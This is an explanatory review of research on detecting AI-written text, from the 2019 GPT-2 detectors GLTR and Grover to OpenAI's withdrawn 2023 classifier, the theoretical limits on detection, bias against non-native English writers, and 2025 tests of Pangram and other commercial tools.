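# Expert opinion on detecting AI-written text, from GPT-2 to ChatGPT and after

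## The first detectors: OpenAI's GPT-2 detector, GLTR and Grover in 2019

AI text detection is the attempt to work out whether a person or a language model wrote a piece of text. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of writing to predict the next word, and they write by predicting one word after another. A detector is a program that judges whether a text is human or machine writing from the finished text alone. Researchers had been trying to spot computer-made content since at least 2008, but the detectors people argue about now go back to 2019, when a language model called GPT-2 began producing whole paragraphs that casual readers took for human writing. Expert opinion on whether detectors work has changed more than once since then, and it was more cautious at first than the usual account suggests.

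The AI laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. Citing worries about malicious use, it held back the full model and released a much smaller one (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Some researchers thought this was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI released larger versions in May, August and November, going from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in February to 1.5 billion in November. It wanted the delay to give other people time to prepare, including by working on detection, and with the May version it released a large set of GPT-2 outputs for anyone who wanted to build a detector.

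### How a model picks words

A language model uses the text so far to compute how likely each entry in its vocabulary is to come next. GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries, and some are fragments of words, so papers count "tokens" instead of words. The program then uses a separate rule to pick one entry, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. Researchers call the picking step "sampling", and the choice of rule matters a great deal.

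Always choosing the most probable next word produces poor text. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, tried it with GPT-2, and about 74% of the passages got stuck in a loop. Drawing words at random, in proportion to their probabilities, also works badly. There are tens of thousands of unlikely words, so one of them gets picked often, and a single bad pick throws off everything after it. People who generate text therefore usually exclude the least probable words. Top-k sampling allows only the k most probable words at each step, often 40. Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed, keeps the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to some threshold p, such as 0.95, so it allows fewer words when the next one is obvious and more when many would fit.

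Human writers follow no such rule, and the difference shows up in perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. If the model gave the words that came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, … up to p_N, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). A text in which every word had a 1 in 12 chance has a perplexity of 12. Holtzman and colleagues measured 12.38 for human web text under GPT-2. Top-40 sampling produced text that was far too predictable, with a perplexity of 6.88, while unrestricted sampling gave 22.73, which was far too unpredictable. Nucleus sampling gave 13.13, close to the human figure. The researchers suspected that people avoid stating the obvious, and that training bigger models to predict one word at a time was unlikely to reproduce the habit.

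### How to score a detector

Most detectors give each text a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. The detection rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector labels correctly. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it labels as AI-written. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

Most of the 2019 results are reported as either AUROC, which the papers mostly write as AUC, or accuracy. AUROC measures a detector's performance across all thresholds, so it doesn't require choosing one. It equals the chance that a randomly picked machine text gets a higher score than a randomly picked human one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Accuracy is the share of all texts labelled correctly, usually on a test that is half human and half machine. Both are useful for comparing detectors, but neither gives the number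 of innocent writers a detector would accuse.

### GLTR: colouring the predictable words

GLTR (Giant Language model Test Room, pronounced "glitter") came from Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. It colors each word in a passage by how predictable it is and leaves the user to judge whether a machine wrote the text. At each position, a small public model ranks its whole vocabulary by probability. The actual next word turns green if it is in the top 10, yellow if it is in the top 100, red if it is in the top 1,000, and purple otherwise. Human prose has plenty of red and purple, and in a blog post introducing the tool, Strobelt and Gehrmann observed that these surprising words tend to convey the message. Their main example was OpenAI's sample story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, generated by the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 that OpenAI was still withholding. The story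 came out almost entirely green and yellow, even though GLTR was using a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth the size.

GLTR depends on one assumption, that machines stick to likely words because those read fluently. In Harvard SEAS's *Visual forensics to detect fake text*, Strobelt said that mistakes used to give machine text away, but that now the sign was its "highly probable (and somewhat boring) words".

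To check that the colours carry information, Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019), in *GLTR*, took 50 articles from each of six sources. The human sources were children's books, New York Times articles and scientific abstracts. The machine sources were GPT-2 with top-40 sampling, GPT-2 at a low "temperature" (a setting that makes likely words even likelier), and Heliograf, the Washington Post's automatic writer of local sports and election stories. A simple classifier that used only the share of words in each colour reached an AUROC of 0.87 on sources left out of its training. A classifier that used word counts, with no language model, reached 0.63. The 0.87 is a decent result for four numbers per document, but it comes from only 300 articles, and both GPT-2 settings favour likely words, so the test built in GLTR's assumption that machine text does so.

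Within months, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) reported a harder test in *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*. They used the same four colour counts to tell GPT-2 text from human web pages of the kind GPT-2 had learned from, and the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.56, barely better than guessing. They attributed the gap to the human texts in the earlier test, because children's books and scientific abstracts differ from GPT-2's output in ways unrelated to who wrote them. That probably explains much of the gap, but it can't explain all of it, because the low scores include top-40 text ranked by the same GPT-2 model that wrote it. Such text should contain almost no word outside the top 40, so the colour counts should have detected it easily. The 0.52 for top-40 text is therefore somewhat suspect too.

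GLTR was designed to help human readers, though, and its better-known result comes from testing them. Gehrmann and colleagues gave 35 students in a university language-processing class five texts to judge, then a short tutorial on the colours, then five more texts with the colours switched on. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 72.3%. Three of the five texts in each round were machine-made, so the unaided students did worse than the 60% they would have scored by calling everything fake. They too often mistook machine text for human writing, particularly text from Heliograf. The gain is large and statistically solid for such a small group. But the study can't separate the effect of the colours from that of the tutorial and a first round of practice, since every student did the rounds in the same order.

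Strobelt and Gehrmann acknowledged that GLTR handles one text at a time, needs a user who knows the language well, and assumes a simple sampling rule. They noted that someone could evade it by changing that rule, but speculated that this would force the model to use unlikely words and make the text worse, leaving other traces.

### Grover: the forger as detective

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, built Grover to combat fake news. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* describes the model, which has the same design as GPT-2 and was trained on 120 gigabytes of news. Given a headline, a date and the name of a news site, Grover writes the article. When it rewrote propaganda written by people, paid raters found the result more trustworthy than the original, by 2.42 to 2.19 on a three-point scale.

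The same model, with a small classifying layer on top, also worked as a detector. Zellers and colleagues trained it on 5,000 Grover articles and 5,000 human ones, and tested it on 8,000 more. Their headline numbers are 92% accuracy for Grover against 73% for the best other detectors. Their detailed results make the comparison less simple. These are the accuracies against text from the largest Grover, at whichever sampling threshold made detection hardest:

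| Detector | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% |
| Grover, medium | 355 million | 79.5% |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% |
| Grover, smallest | 124 million | 71.3% |
| FastText (counts short word sequences) | 11 million | 63.8% |

BERT is a Google model that reads text in both directions and fills in gaps. Neither it nor any other rival in the table is close in size to the largest Grover. At matched size, Grover beats GPT-2 by about nine percentage points, but accuracy falls by more than that, from 91.6% to 79.5%, when the detector is smaller than the generator. The side with the larger model usually wins, which puts a defender who expects a well-funded opponent at a disadvantage.

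The result also depended on having 5,000 examples from the same generator the detector would face. Zellers and colleagues imagined a platform collecting training articles from an account it had blocked, but a new account would provide none. When they reduced the examples from the largest Grover to a handful, accuracy fell to around 50%, no better than chance. Adding articles from the medium Grover raised it to about 78%, which is a useful improvement but requires access to a weaker version of the attacker's model.

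Zellers and colleagues argued that even fluent generated text is detectable, whichever way the generator samples. A model is trained to continue human writing, but when it generates, it has to continue its own, and small oddities accumulate. With unrestricted sampling, they found that the perplexity of Grover's text was higher than that of human text, and that the gap widened as the article went on. Excluding the tail of improbable words prevents this drift but makes the text detectable in another way. If a generator uses nucleus sampling with p = 0.96, every word it writes comes from the top 96% of the probability. If the model's probabilities are about right, each word a human writes falls inside that region with probability 0.96, so the chance that all n words do is 0.96ⁿ. That is 1.7% for 100 words and about 1 in 3,500 for 200. A long text with no words from the tail is therefore suspicious,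 even if its average perplexity matches that of human writing.

Detection was hardest at intermediate values of p, somewhere from 0.94 to 0.98, but still far from impossible. The argument also explains why Grover was best at detecting its own text. A model can detect that the tail is missing only if it places the start of the tail where the generator does, and a different model places it elsewhere.

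If the best detector is the generator itself, keeping the generator private deprives defenders of their best tool. Attackers could build their own anyway, since Zellers and colleagues put the cost of training the largest Grover at about $25,000. Rowan Zellers made the case for release at more length in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought existing generators were too weak and too hard to steer to do much damage, and that the real danger lay in larger models that others would train. His group published the smaller Grovers and shared the largest with more than 30 research teams who applied for it. He also reported that Grover flagged GPT-2's news articles with 96% accuracy without having trained on any.

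Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues took the most confident position on detection in 2019, but with warnings. Their project page, *Grover* (2019), describes the model as "not a panacea" and warns that its performance might degrade in practice, and that false positives and false negatives would both have serious consequences. The paper recommended that platforms scan news articles automatically but have people check the results, because the detector might flag real news.

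### OpenAI's detector, and why 95% was too low

In May, Clark, Radford and Wu published OpenAI's first detector, a deliberately crude baseline that looked only at which words and word pairs a text contained. It was right 92.7% of the time on text the full GPT-2 generated with top-40 sampling, partly because such text underuses proper names and overuses pronouns. On unrestricted samples it was right 74.3% of the time. Its accuracy was some 15 points lower on passages of about 500 characters. When the team trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, accuracy on top-40 text fell to 70.2%, and about half of the drop was because reviews are short.

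In August 2019, when OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, it wrote under the heading "Detection isn't simple" that a deployed detection system would likely need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate on a variety of text. Detection methods at the time reached accuracies in the low to mid-90s.

The gap between 95% and 99.9% accuracy matters a lot when the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among those checked, is low. On a hypothetical platform with 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, a detector with a 95% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would flag 95 machine posts and 495 human ones, so about five out of six accusations would be wrong. With rates of 99.9% and 0.1%, it would flag practically all the machine posts and about 10 human ones. The results would be broadly similar wherever most writers are honest.

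The detector OpenAI released in November, along with the full GPT-2, was much stronger than the baseline. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe training RoBERTa, a relative of BERT built to read text rather than write it, to tell GPT-2's output from WebText, the web pages GPT-2 had learned from. The test set had 5,000 samples of each kind, all 510 tokens long. The detector was about 95% accurate on text from the largest GPT-2. OpenAI judged this "not high enough accuracy for standalone detection" and said a platform would have to combine it with human judgement, public education and metadata, such as how long a text took to write or how many accounts share an internet address. OpenAI also expected detection to get harder as models grew.

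Solaiman and colleagues partly disagreed with Grover's central claim that the best detector of a model's text is the model itself. They found that a detector built on RoBERTa, which is not suited to generating text, was better at identifying GPT-2's output than a detector of the same size built on GPT-2. If that result holds, it somewhat weakens the argument that generators should be published because defenders need them to build the best detectors. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that release helps defenders, but said it also helps people who misuse the models.

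They also reported a case where a detector was useful despite a low detection rate. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and ran Grover on the results. Grover missed most of them, but it almost never flagged human text, so if it flagged even one or two percent of the posts from a single network, that would be reasonable grounds for suspicion. This works for monitoring an account with hundreds of posts, but it doesn't help a teacher with one essay.

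### What the good numbers depended on

Text length affected every detector's accuracy, and OpenAI's passed 90% only at around 70 English words. The sampling rule mattered more. A version of OpenAI's detector trained on top-40 text from the largest GPT-2 was about 99% accurate on more of the same, but about 50% accurate on unrestricted samples from the same model. Ippolito and colleagues found a similar drop with a BERT detector, from 90.1% to 43.8%, which is below chance. Training on nucleus samples largely fixed this in both studies and gave OpenAI's detector much of its robustness. However, someone trying to avoid detection can choose a sampling rule that the detector wasn't trained on.

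Unfamiliar subject matter was another weak point. In *Real or Fake?* (2019), Bakhtin, Gross and colleagues, mostly at Facebook, found that their detector coped fairly well when the generator had a different architecture, but badly when the generator had learned from different writing. When trained on novels and tested on Wikipedia-style text, the detector was 59.1% accurate. Training on novels, news and Wikipedia together restored its accuracy, so varied training data helped here too, as long as the builders included the right kinds of writing.

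In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) accepted that detectors could find machine text, even a single generated sentence inside a human article. But they doubted that this would help against fake news once honest writers also used autocomplete, however accurate the detectors became. They had Grover add true and false sentences to news stories, then trained a Grover detector to pick out the false ones. It scored 71%, but only 53% when the falsehood was a pair of flipped negations in a real article. People often change their style when they lie, but language models write the same way whether a claim is true or false.

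Researchers' optimism in 2019 was narrower than the accuracy figures suggest. Zellers was optimistic that defenders with open access to strong generators could keep up. Gehrmann and Strobelt hoped to help people judge text better rather than replace them. Ippolito and colleagues expected automatic detectors to pull further ahead of human readers, but doubted that GLTR's colour highlighting would keep working as generators improved. OpenAI had the most accurate detector for GPT-2, the most famous model, but was the least impressed by its own detector. Solaiman and colleagues warned that a good enough generator would match the true distribution of human text, and that no method that looks only at the content would then suffice. OpenAI nevertheless tried again with a public classifier, which it launched and withdrew in 2023.

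## OpenAI's withdrawn classifier and the impossibility theorem of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Edward Tian, a 22-year-old computer science student at Princeton, wrote a detector called GPTZero over his winter break and unveiled it on 2 January 2023, giving teachers a tool for spotting essays written by ChatGPT. More than 30,000 people used it in the first week, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Student creates app to detect essays written by AI*. GPTZero relied on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, and on "burstiness", meaning how much the writing varies, for example in sentence length. Tian assumed that people write less predictably and less evenly than ChatGPT.

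### From a student's app to 65 million essays

Later that month, *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) used probabilities in a cleverer way. A model tends to generate words to which it assigns high probability, so replacing a few of them usually makes the passage less probable under that model. But replacing words in human writing can move its probability either way. DetectGPT therefore has a second model replace about 15% of the words, repeats this many times, and measures how far the average log probability of the altered versions falls below the original's. A large drop suggests that the first model generated the passage.

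DetectGPT reached an AUROC of 0.95 on fake news articles from GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters. The best earlier method that needed no training examples reached 0.81. On Wikipedia-style passages from the same model, DetectGPT reached only 0.79. Its standard form also requires probabilities from the model that wrote the text, which OpenAI didn't provide for ChatGPT.

Turnitin, which already sold plagiarism checking to universities, brought detection into ordinary teaching. In February, Turnitin (2023) announced a detector that caught 97% of ChatGPT and GPT-3 writing in its lab, with a false positive rate below 1%. The company switched it on for existing customers on 4 April. More than 10,700 institutions and 2.1 million educators gained access without having to install anything, according to the press release in eSchool News, *Turnitin Turns On AI Writing Detection Capabilities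 for Educators and Institutions* (2023). Baylor University told staff about the feature the same day in *AI Detection Added to Turnitin* (2023).

Within three months, 98% of Turnitin's customers had adopted the detector and had run it on 65 million essays, according to company figures in Times Higher Education. The University of Toronto discouraged the use of all AI detectors, according to *Finding ChatGPT*, its profile of a graduate who co-founded GPTZero. But most universities with access to Turnitin's tool adopted it before anyone independent had verified its accuracy.

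### What a 26% detection rate means

OpenAI launched a free classifier on 31 January 2023. It was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on pairs of texts about the same topic, one by a person and one by an AI, including AIs from other companies. According to the announcement, *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023), the classifier detected 26% of the AI writing and wrongly flagged 9% of the human writing in a "challenge set" of English texts. OpenAI wrote that it was "impossible to reliably detect all AI-written text" and that nobody should use the classifier as the main basis for a decision. It called the tool very unreliable below 1,000 characters and thought it unclear whether detectors would have the advantage in the long run. In 2019, OpenAI had likewise judged even 95% accuracy too low for a detector to work alone.

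Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which AI wrote 100. At OpenAI's reported rates, the classifier would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the 900 human ones. AI would have written about 24% of the flagged essays, compared with 10% of all the essays, so a flag would be some evidence of AI use, but about three out of four flagged students would be innocent. A pass would be even weaker evidence of human authorship, because the 74 AI essays the classifier missed would still make up about 8% of those it passed.

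The result depends heavily on the base rate. If AI wrote half of the essays, the same classifier would produce 130 correct flags and 45 false ones, so 74% of its flags would be right. Lower error rates also help. With Turnitin's claimed 97% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, the original 1,000 essays would yield 97 correct flags and 9 false ones, so about 92% would be right. But those rates came from Turnitin's own lab. Even at 1%, Turnitin would falsely flag about 585,000 of those 65 million essays if people wrote nine in ten of them.

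Turnitin's own explanations confused the matter. Annie Chechitelli, its chief product officer, told EdWeek Market Brief (*Turnitin Latest Company to Debut AI-Writing Detection Tool*) that the company kept false positives below 1% by flagging text only when it was "98 percent sure". A year after the launch, Turnitin put its false positive rate for single sentences at around 4%, and told The Hindu that a highlighted sentence therefore had a 4% likelihood of being human-written. That doesn't follow, because the likelihood also depends on the share of sentences written by AI. Schnell (2026) similarly notes in *Who Wrote This?* that a detector's "98% AI-generated" could be a probability, a share of sentences, or a raw score rescaled to look like a percentage, and an instructor can't tell which from the number alone.

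OpenAI's figures probably understate how well its classifier did on typical coursework, since the name "challenge set" suggests hard examples. The review *AI for scientific integrity* summarises a 2023 comparison covering 32 university courses. On average, the classifier missed 49% of ChatGPT's answers, compared with 74% of the AI-written text in OpenAI's challenge set, and GPTZero missed 32%.

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch. In a note on the original post, it cited the tool's "low rate of accuracy" and said it was now researching provenance techniques. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW Sydney, concluded that if the company with all the inside information had given up, there was "probably no hope for outsiders like Turnitin". His inference is reasonable but could be wrong, because OpenAI's classifier was meant for any English text from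 many models, and it is easier to build a detector for one kind of essay.

### Perplexity and non-native writers

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher one for some group of writers. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, April 2023) tested seven detectors, including GPTZero, on two sets of human essays. One set was 91 practice or exam essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational forum. These all dated from 2020 or earlier, before ChatGPT. The other was 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

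The detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the TOEFL essays but only about 5% of the American ones. Times Higher Education reported the published 61.3% figure in *AI text detectors 'biased against non-native English speakers'*. All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

Liang and colleagues attributed the false positives to low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily predict the words. People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and safer sentence patterns, which makes their text more predictable, and a detector that treats predictable text as machine-written will flag it. The 18 essays that every detector flagged had significantly lower perplexity than the rest. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, their perplexity rose and the average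 false positive rate fell to about 12%, which is hard to explain unless the detectors were responding to word choice.

They also did the reverse, using ChatGPT to simplify the American essays, and the share flagged rose from 5% to 57%. This is weaker evidence, because a detector that flagged essays ChatGPT had rewritten wasn't clearly wrong.

The study has other limits, several of which Liang and colleagues acknowledged. The samples are small, and most of the detectors were built on GPT-2. The comparison is rough because American 13-year-olds differ from TOEFL candidates in much more than their first language. The "OpenAI" detector appears, from its web address, to be the old GPT-2 detector, so the study doesn't seem to have tested the 2023 classifier. Still, a gap of 5% to 61% is too big for sample size to explain, and it justified the researchers' warning against using these detectors to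 judge students, particularly non-native speakers.

Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the TOEFL and the GRE, a graduate admissions test, got a very different result in 2024. *Effects of Generation Model on Detecting AI-generated Essays in a Writing Test* (Zu, Fauss and Li, 2025) reports that Jiang's team took 10,000 essays by GRE candidates and 10,000 by ChatGPT, written for 50 GRE writing tasks, and trained detectors on them. The best detector was nearly 100% accurate on essays it had not been trained on, with no evidence of bias against non-native speakers. In a short video for ETS, Jiang says fairness was one of the things the team set out to examine.

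Jiang's detectors also used perplexity, computed with GPT-2, so a detector can use perplexity without being biased. They combined it with measures of grammar, vocabulary and organisation, and their examples of human writing came from thousands of people who had taken the same test. A detector trained this way can probably learn that predictable wording with grammatical mistakes suggests a human writer, since ChatGPT makes few such mistakes.

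Schnell regards the two studies as compatible because one tested general detectors on a population they weren't built for, while the other tested detectors custom-built for the population being tested. In *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, also from ETS, Hao (2026) writes that detection is easier in standardised tests because the questions and time limits are fixed, supervisors watch the candidates, and the organisers have a huge stock of genuine answers to compare against. Hao considers accurate detection outside such settings an unsolved problem.

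A detector's accuracy depends on knowing which model cheats will use. Zu and colleagues trained detectors on human and GPT-3.5 essays from an English proficiency test, then tested them on 1,000 GPT-4 essays. A detector based on linguistic features and perplexity missed 522, and a stronger one based on RoBERTa missed 84. Training on essays from both models nearly eliminated the RoBERTa detector's misses. The unfamiliar model didn't lead to more false accusations, so a test organiser whose detector isn't trained on the latest models will mostly miss cheats rather than punish honest candidates.

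### A limit on every detector

In March 2023, five computer scientists at the University of Maryland released *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023). Their experiments showed that rewriting machine-generated text lowers detection rates, and they proved a limit that applies to any possible detector.

The limit depends on total variation distance (TV), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A human writer and the model each have some probability of producing any given essay. Adding these up over a collection of essays gives a total probability for each source, and TV is the largest difference between the two totals for any collection. It is 0 if both sources produce every essay with the same probability, and 1 if no essay could come from both.

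Once someone has set its threshold, a detector amounts to such a collection, namely all the essays it would flag. Its detection rate is the probability that a machine essay is in the collection, and its false positive rate is the probability that a human essay is. The difference between them can't be larger than TV, so:

detection rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

To get from here to AUROC, plot the detection rate (upwards) against the false positive rate (across) for every threshold. AUROC is the area under that curve, inside a square with sides of length 1. The best curve the inequality allows starts at height TV on the left edge and climbs at 45 degrees. It reaches the top of the square when the false positive rate is 1 − TV, and stays there. The only area it misses is a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − TV, and the area of that triangle is (1 − TV)²/2. Therefore:

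AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − TV)²/2 = 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

With TV = 0.1, AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, which is close to guessing. Schnell gives a companion formula for a test that is half human and half machine, where the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2. These are the limits for a few values of TV:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible accuracy on a half-and-half test |
|---|---|---|
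| 0.05 | 0.549 | 52.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 0.680 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 95% |

The mathematics is sound, but the theorem shows only that every detector is bad if TV is small. Whether TV is small for any real model is a separate, empirical question.

The inequality also means that a detector's performance sets a minimum for TV. OpenAI's classifier caught 26% of AI text and mislabeled 9% of human text, which shows only that TV was at least 0.17 on the challenge set. DetectGPT's AUROC of 0.95 on GPT-NeoX news articles requires a TV of at least 0.68, and Jiang's near-perfect accuracy requires a TV close to 1 for GRE essays. In those last two settings, at least, human and machine text were far apart. Mitchell and colleagues made a similar reply to the theorem in a later version of their paper. Their detector still worked well on the largest public models, which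 suggested to them that TV may not be closely tied to a model's size or ability. They added that training a chatbot on human feedback, instead of only to predict text, might weaken the link further.

In the first version of their paper, Sadasivan and colleagues stated that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text falls as models improve, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. They concluded that their results "indicate the impossibility of developing reliable detectors in practical scenarios". In the 2025 revision, they included measurements and concluded from them only that reliable detection "would become increasingly difficult", which is much easier to defend.

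In one measurement, the researchers compared text from the four sizes of GPT-2 with the human web pages in WebText. Nobody can estimate the probability of every possible text, so they sorted the vocabulary into five groups and replaced each word with its group's label. The total variation (TV) distance between the resulting label sequences fell steadily as the models grew. This supports the claim that larger models write more like humans, but it is weak evidence of how large the distance is, because merging words into five groups removes most of the differences a detector could use. OpenAI's 2019 detector was about 95% accurate at telling the largest GPT-2 from WebText, which implies that the real TV for those passages was 0.9 or more.

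The theorem is perhaps most useful when applied to one group of people at a time. Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out that if a model writes like a particular group, a detector must either miss much of the model's text or falsely flag many people in the group. Liang's TOEFL candidates may have been such a group, at least for detectors that relied mainly on perplexity.

### Many samples or one essay

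Another Maryland team replied within weeks. In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accepted the bound but called the claim of impossibility too conservative, because it assumes that the detector sees only one sample. Their example was a Twitter account that might be a bot, where an investigator can read hundreds of posts and small differences from human writing add up across them.

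For example, if one coin lands heads 55% of the time and another 45%, the TV between them is 0.1. If someone hands you one of the two and you flip it once, your best guess about which it is will be right 55% of the time. After 100 flips it will be right about 84% of the time, and after 400 about 98%. If the coins instead land heads 52.5% and 47.5% of the time, TV halves to 0.05, and you need 400 flips to be right about 84% of the time.

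Chakraborty and colleagues derived the same pattern for text. The number of samples needed to reach a given AUROC is proportional to 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. As long as TV isn't zero, some number of samples is enough.

The two results don't conflict, because they address different questions. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey that compares them, notes that the amount of text available from one source depends on the application. A teacher, for example, often has just one essay to judge.

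The simplest form of the result assumes that the samples are independent and all come from the same source. The sentences of a single essay aren't independent, because they share a topic, an argument and a style. If a teacher counts each sentence as a sample, the thirtieth adds much less information than a thirtieth independent sample would. Chakraborty and colleagues also covered dependent samples, and found that the required number rises with the dependence. Schnell notes that a longer essay never makes the best possible detector worse, but without further assumptions its error rate isn't guaranteed to approach zero as the essay gets longer. The sentences may also come from different sources, if the student wrote half of the essay and ChatGPT the rest.

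A year of a student's essays would help with the shortage of text, but the essays wouldn't be independent samples of human writing. The calculation usually represents human writing as an average over many writers, and these essays all come from one. If she always writes plain, predictable English, a detector that relies on perplexity may flag her every time, and each new essay will make the false accusation look better supported.

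## Pangram and the newer detectors: tests and disputes of 2025 and 2026

Detectors did much better in independent tests from 2025 onwards than in 2023, and the best results came from Pangram, a product of the New York company Pangram Labs. Pangram doesn't use perplexity, and *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) illustrates why with the Declaration of Independence. Language models can predict nearly every word of it because it is in their training data, so a perplexity detector classifies it as machine-written.

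### Training a detector on its own mistakes

Like OpenAI's detectors of 2019 and 2023, Pangram is a neural network trained on labelled examples, so its main novelty is the training data. Emi and Spero, who work for the company, collected about 28 million human-written texts from 2021 or earlier. For each text they used, they had a language model write a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. For example, the mirror of a two-star restaurant review is an AI-written two-star review of the same restaurant. Without mirrors, the network might learn to identify AI text by its topic or length, which doesn't help when a whole class writes on the same question.

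Accuracy levelled off at around 40,000 training examples per type of text and did not rise above 98% even with a million examples in total. Emi and Spero suspected that most examples were too easy to teach the network anything. So they ran the partly trained detector over their huge pool of human texts and picked out the ones it wrongly flagged. They had language models write mirrors of those texts, added both to the training set and trained again, repeating the process until the detector stopped improving. On human texts kept out of this process, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%.

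These are the company's own figures, and it is a bit imprecise with them. It claims in the abstract that its error rates are 38 times lower than those of rival tools. But in the body of the report, Pangram is about 99% accurate, while GPTZero missed 10% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 2% of the human ones, which makes the advantage over GPTZero closer to sixfold.

### Four detectors and 1,992 human passages

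The most thorough outside test, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, August 2025), compared Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and the open-source detector RoBERTa. It used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles and smaller sets of blog posts, résumés and reviews. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

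For each detector and genre, Jabarian and Imas chose the threshold with the largest gap between detection rate and false positive rate. The table shows each detector's highest false positive rate in any genre, then the largest share of AI passages it missed for any genre and model.

| Length of passage | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long (about 800 to 1,000 words) | 0% / 0% | 0.5% / 3.2% | 0.3% / 0.6% | 69% / 22% |
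| Medium (200 to 460 words) | 0.1% / 1.0% | 1.0% / 4.5% | 0.3% / 2.1% | 78% / 29% |
| Short (80 to 130 words) | 0.8% / 2.0% | 2.4% / 7.0% | 2.2% / 4.5% | 52% / 51% |
| Under 50 words | 2.5% / 22% | 3.3% / 44% | left out | 49% / 44% |

Originality.ai refused to score some of the shortest passages. Pangram's 22% looks alarming, but it is apparently two news snippets out of nine.

The thresholds make every detector look better than it is, because Jabarian and Imas picked them knowing which passages were AI-written. Pangram's threshold for restaurant reviews was 0.0021 on a scale from 0 to 1, which nobody would choose in practice. At an ordinary threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on which model wrote them. GPTZero was nearly as good, flagging 0.7% of the human passages and missing 0.3% to 2.9% of the AI ones.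 Originality.ai flagged only 0.1% of the human passages but missed 37% of those written by Claude Opus 4.

The study's best-known result compares detectors under what Jabarian and Imas call a policy cap, the highest false positive rate an institution will accept. The institution sets each detector's threshold to meet the cap, then compares how much AI text each one misses. Pangram was the only detector to meet a cap of 0.5% without losing accuracy, and it missed at most 0.35% of any model's passages. Originality.ai missed between 0.8% and 23%, RoBERTa more than 99%, and GPTZero 100%.

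GPTZero's total failure is partly an artefact of the cap on false positives, though. The cap allowed about 10, but GPTZero seems to have given its top score to about 14 human passages, so no threshold could pass them as human without also passing all the AI text. With a cap of 1%, GPTZero stayed within the limit and missed no more than 2.9% of the AI text.

Jabarian and Imas identify the RoBERTa detector in an appendix as OpenAI's, trained on GPT-2's output. They date it to 2020, but the description fits the one from November 2019, which was about 95% accurate on GPT-2. Against the models of 2025, its AUROC was between 0.40 and 0.78, often close to guessing, and at a threshold of 0.5 it labeled 95% of the human passages AI-written. These results show how poorly a detector performs years later if nobody retrains it. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of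 Chicago summary of the study, claims that commercial detectors beat open-source ones in general, but the RoBERTa results are poor evidence for that because the test included no newer open-source detector.

The corpus probably also made the test easier for Pangram. Half of the human passages came from novels written before 2000, which don't read much like a chatbot. Many came from public collections such as Project Gutenberg, Amazon and Yelp, which Emi and Spero also used for their own benchmark, so Pangram may have trained on some of the same texts.

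Finding no false positives in 1,992 passages also doesn't establish a very low error rate. If the true false positive rate were 0.15%, the chance of seeing no errors would still be about 5% (0.9985^1992). The test therefore can't rule out a rate of one false positive per 660 or so texts. The company claims one in 24,000, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026).

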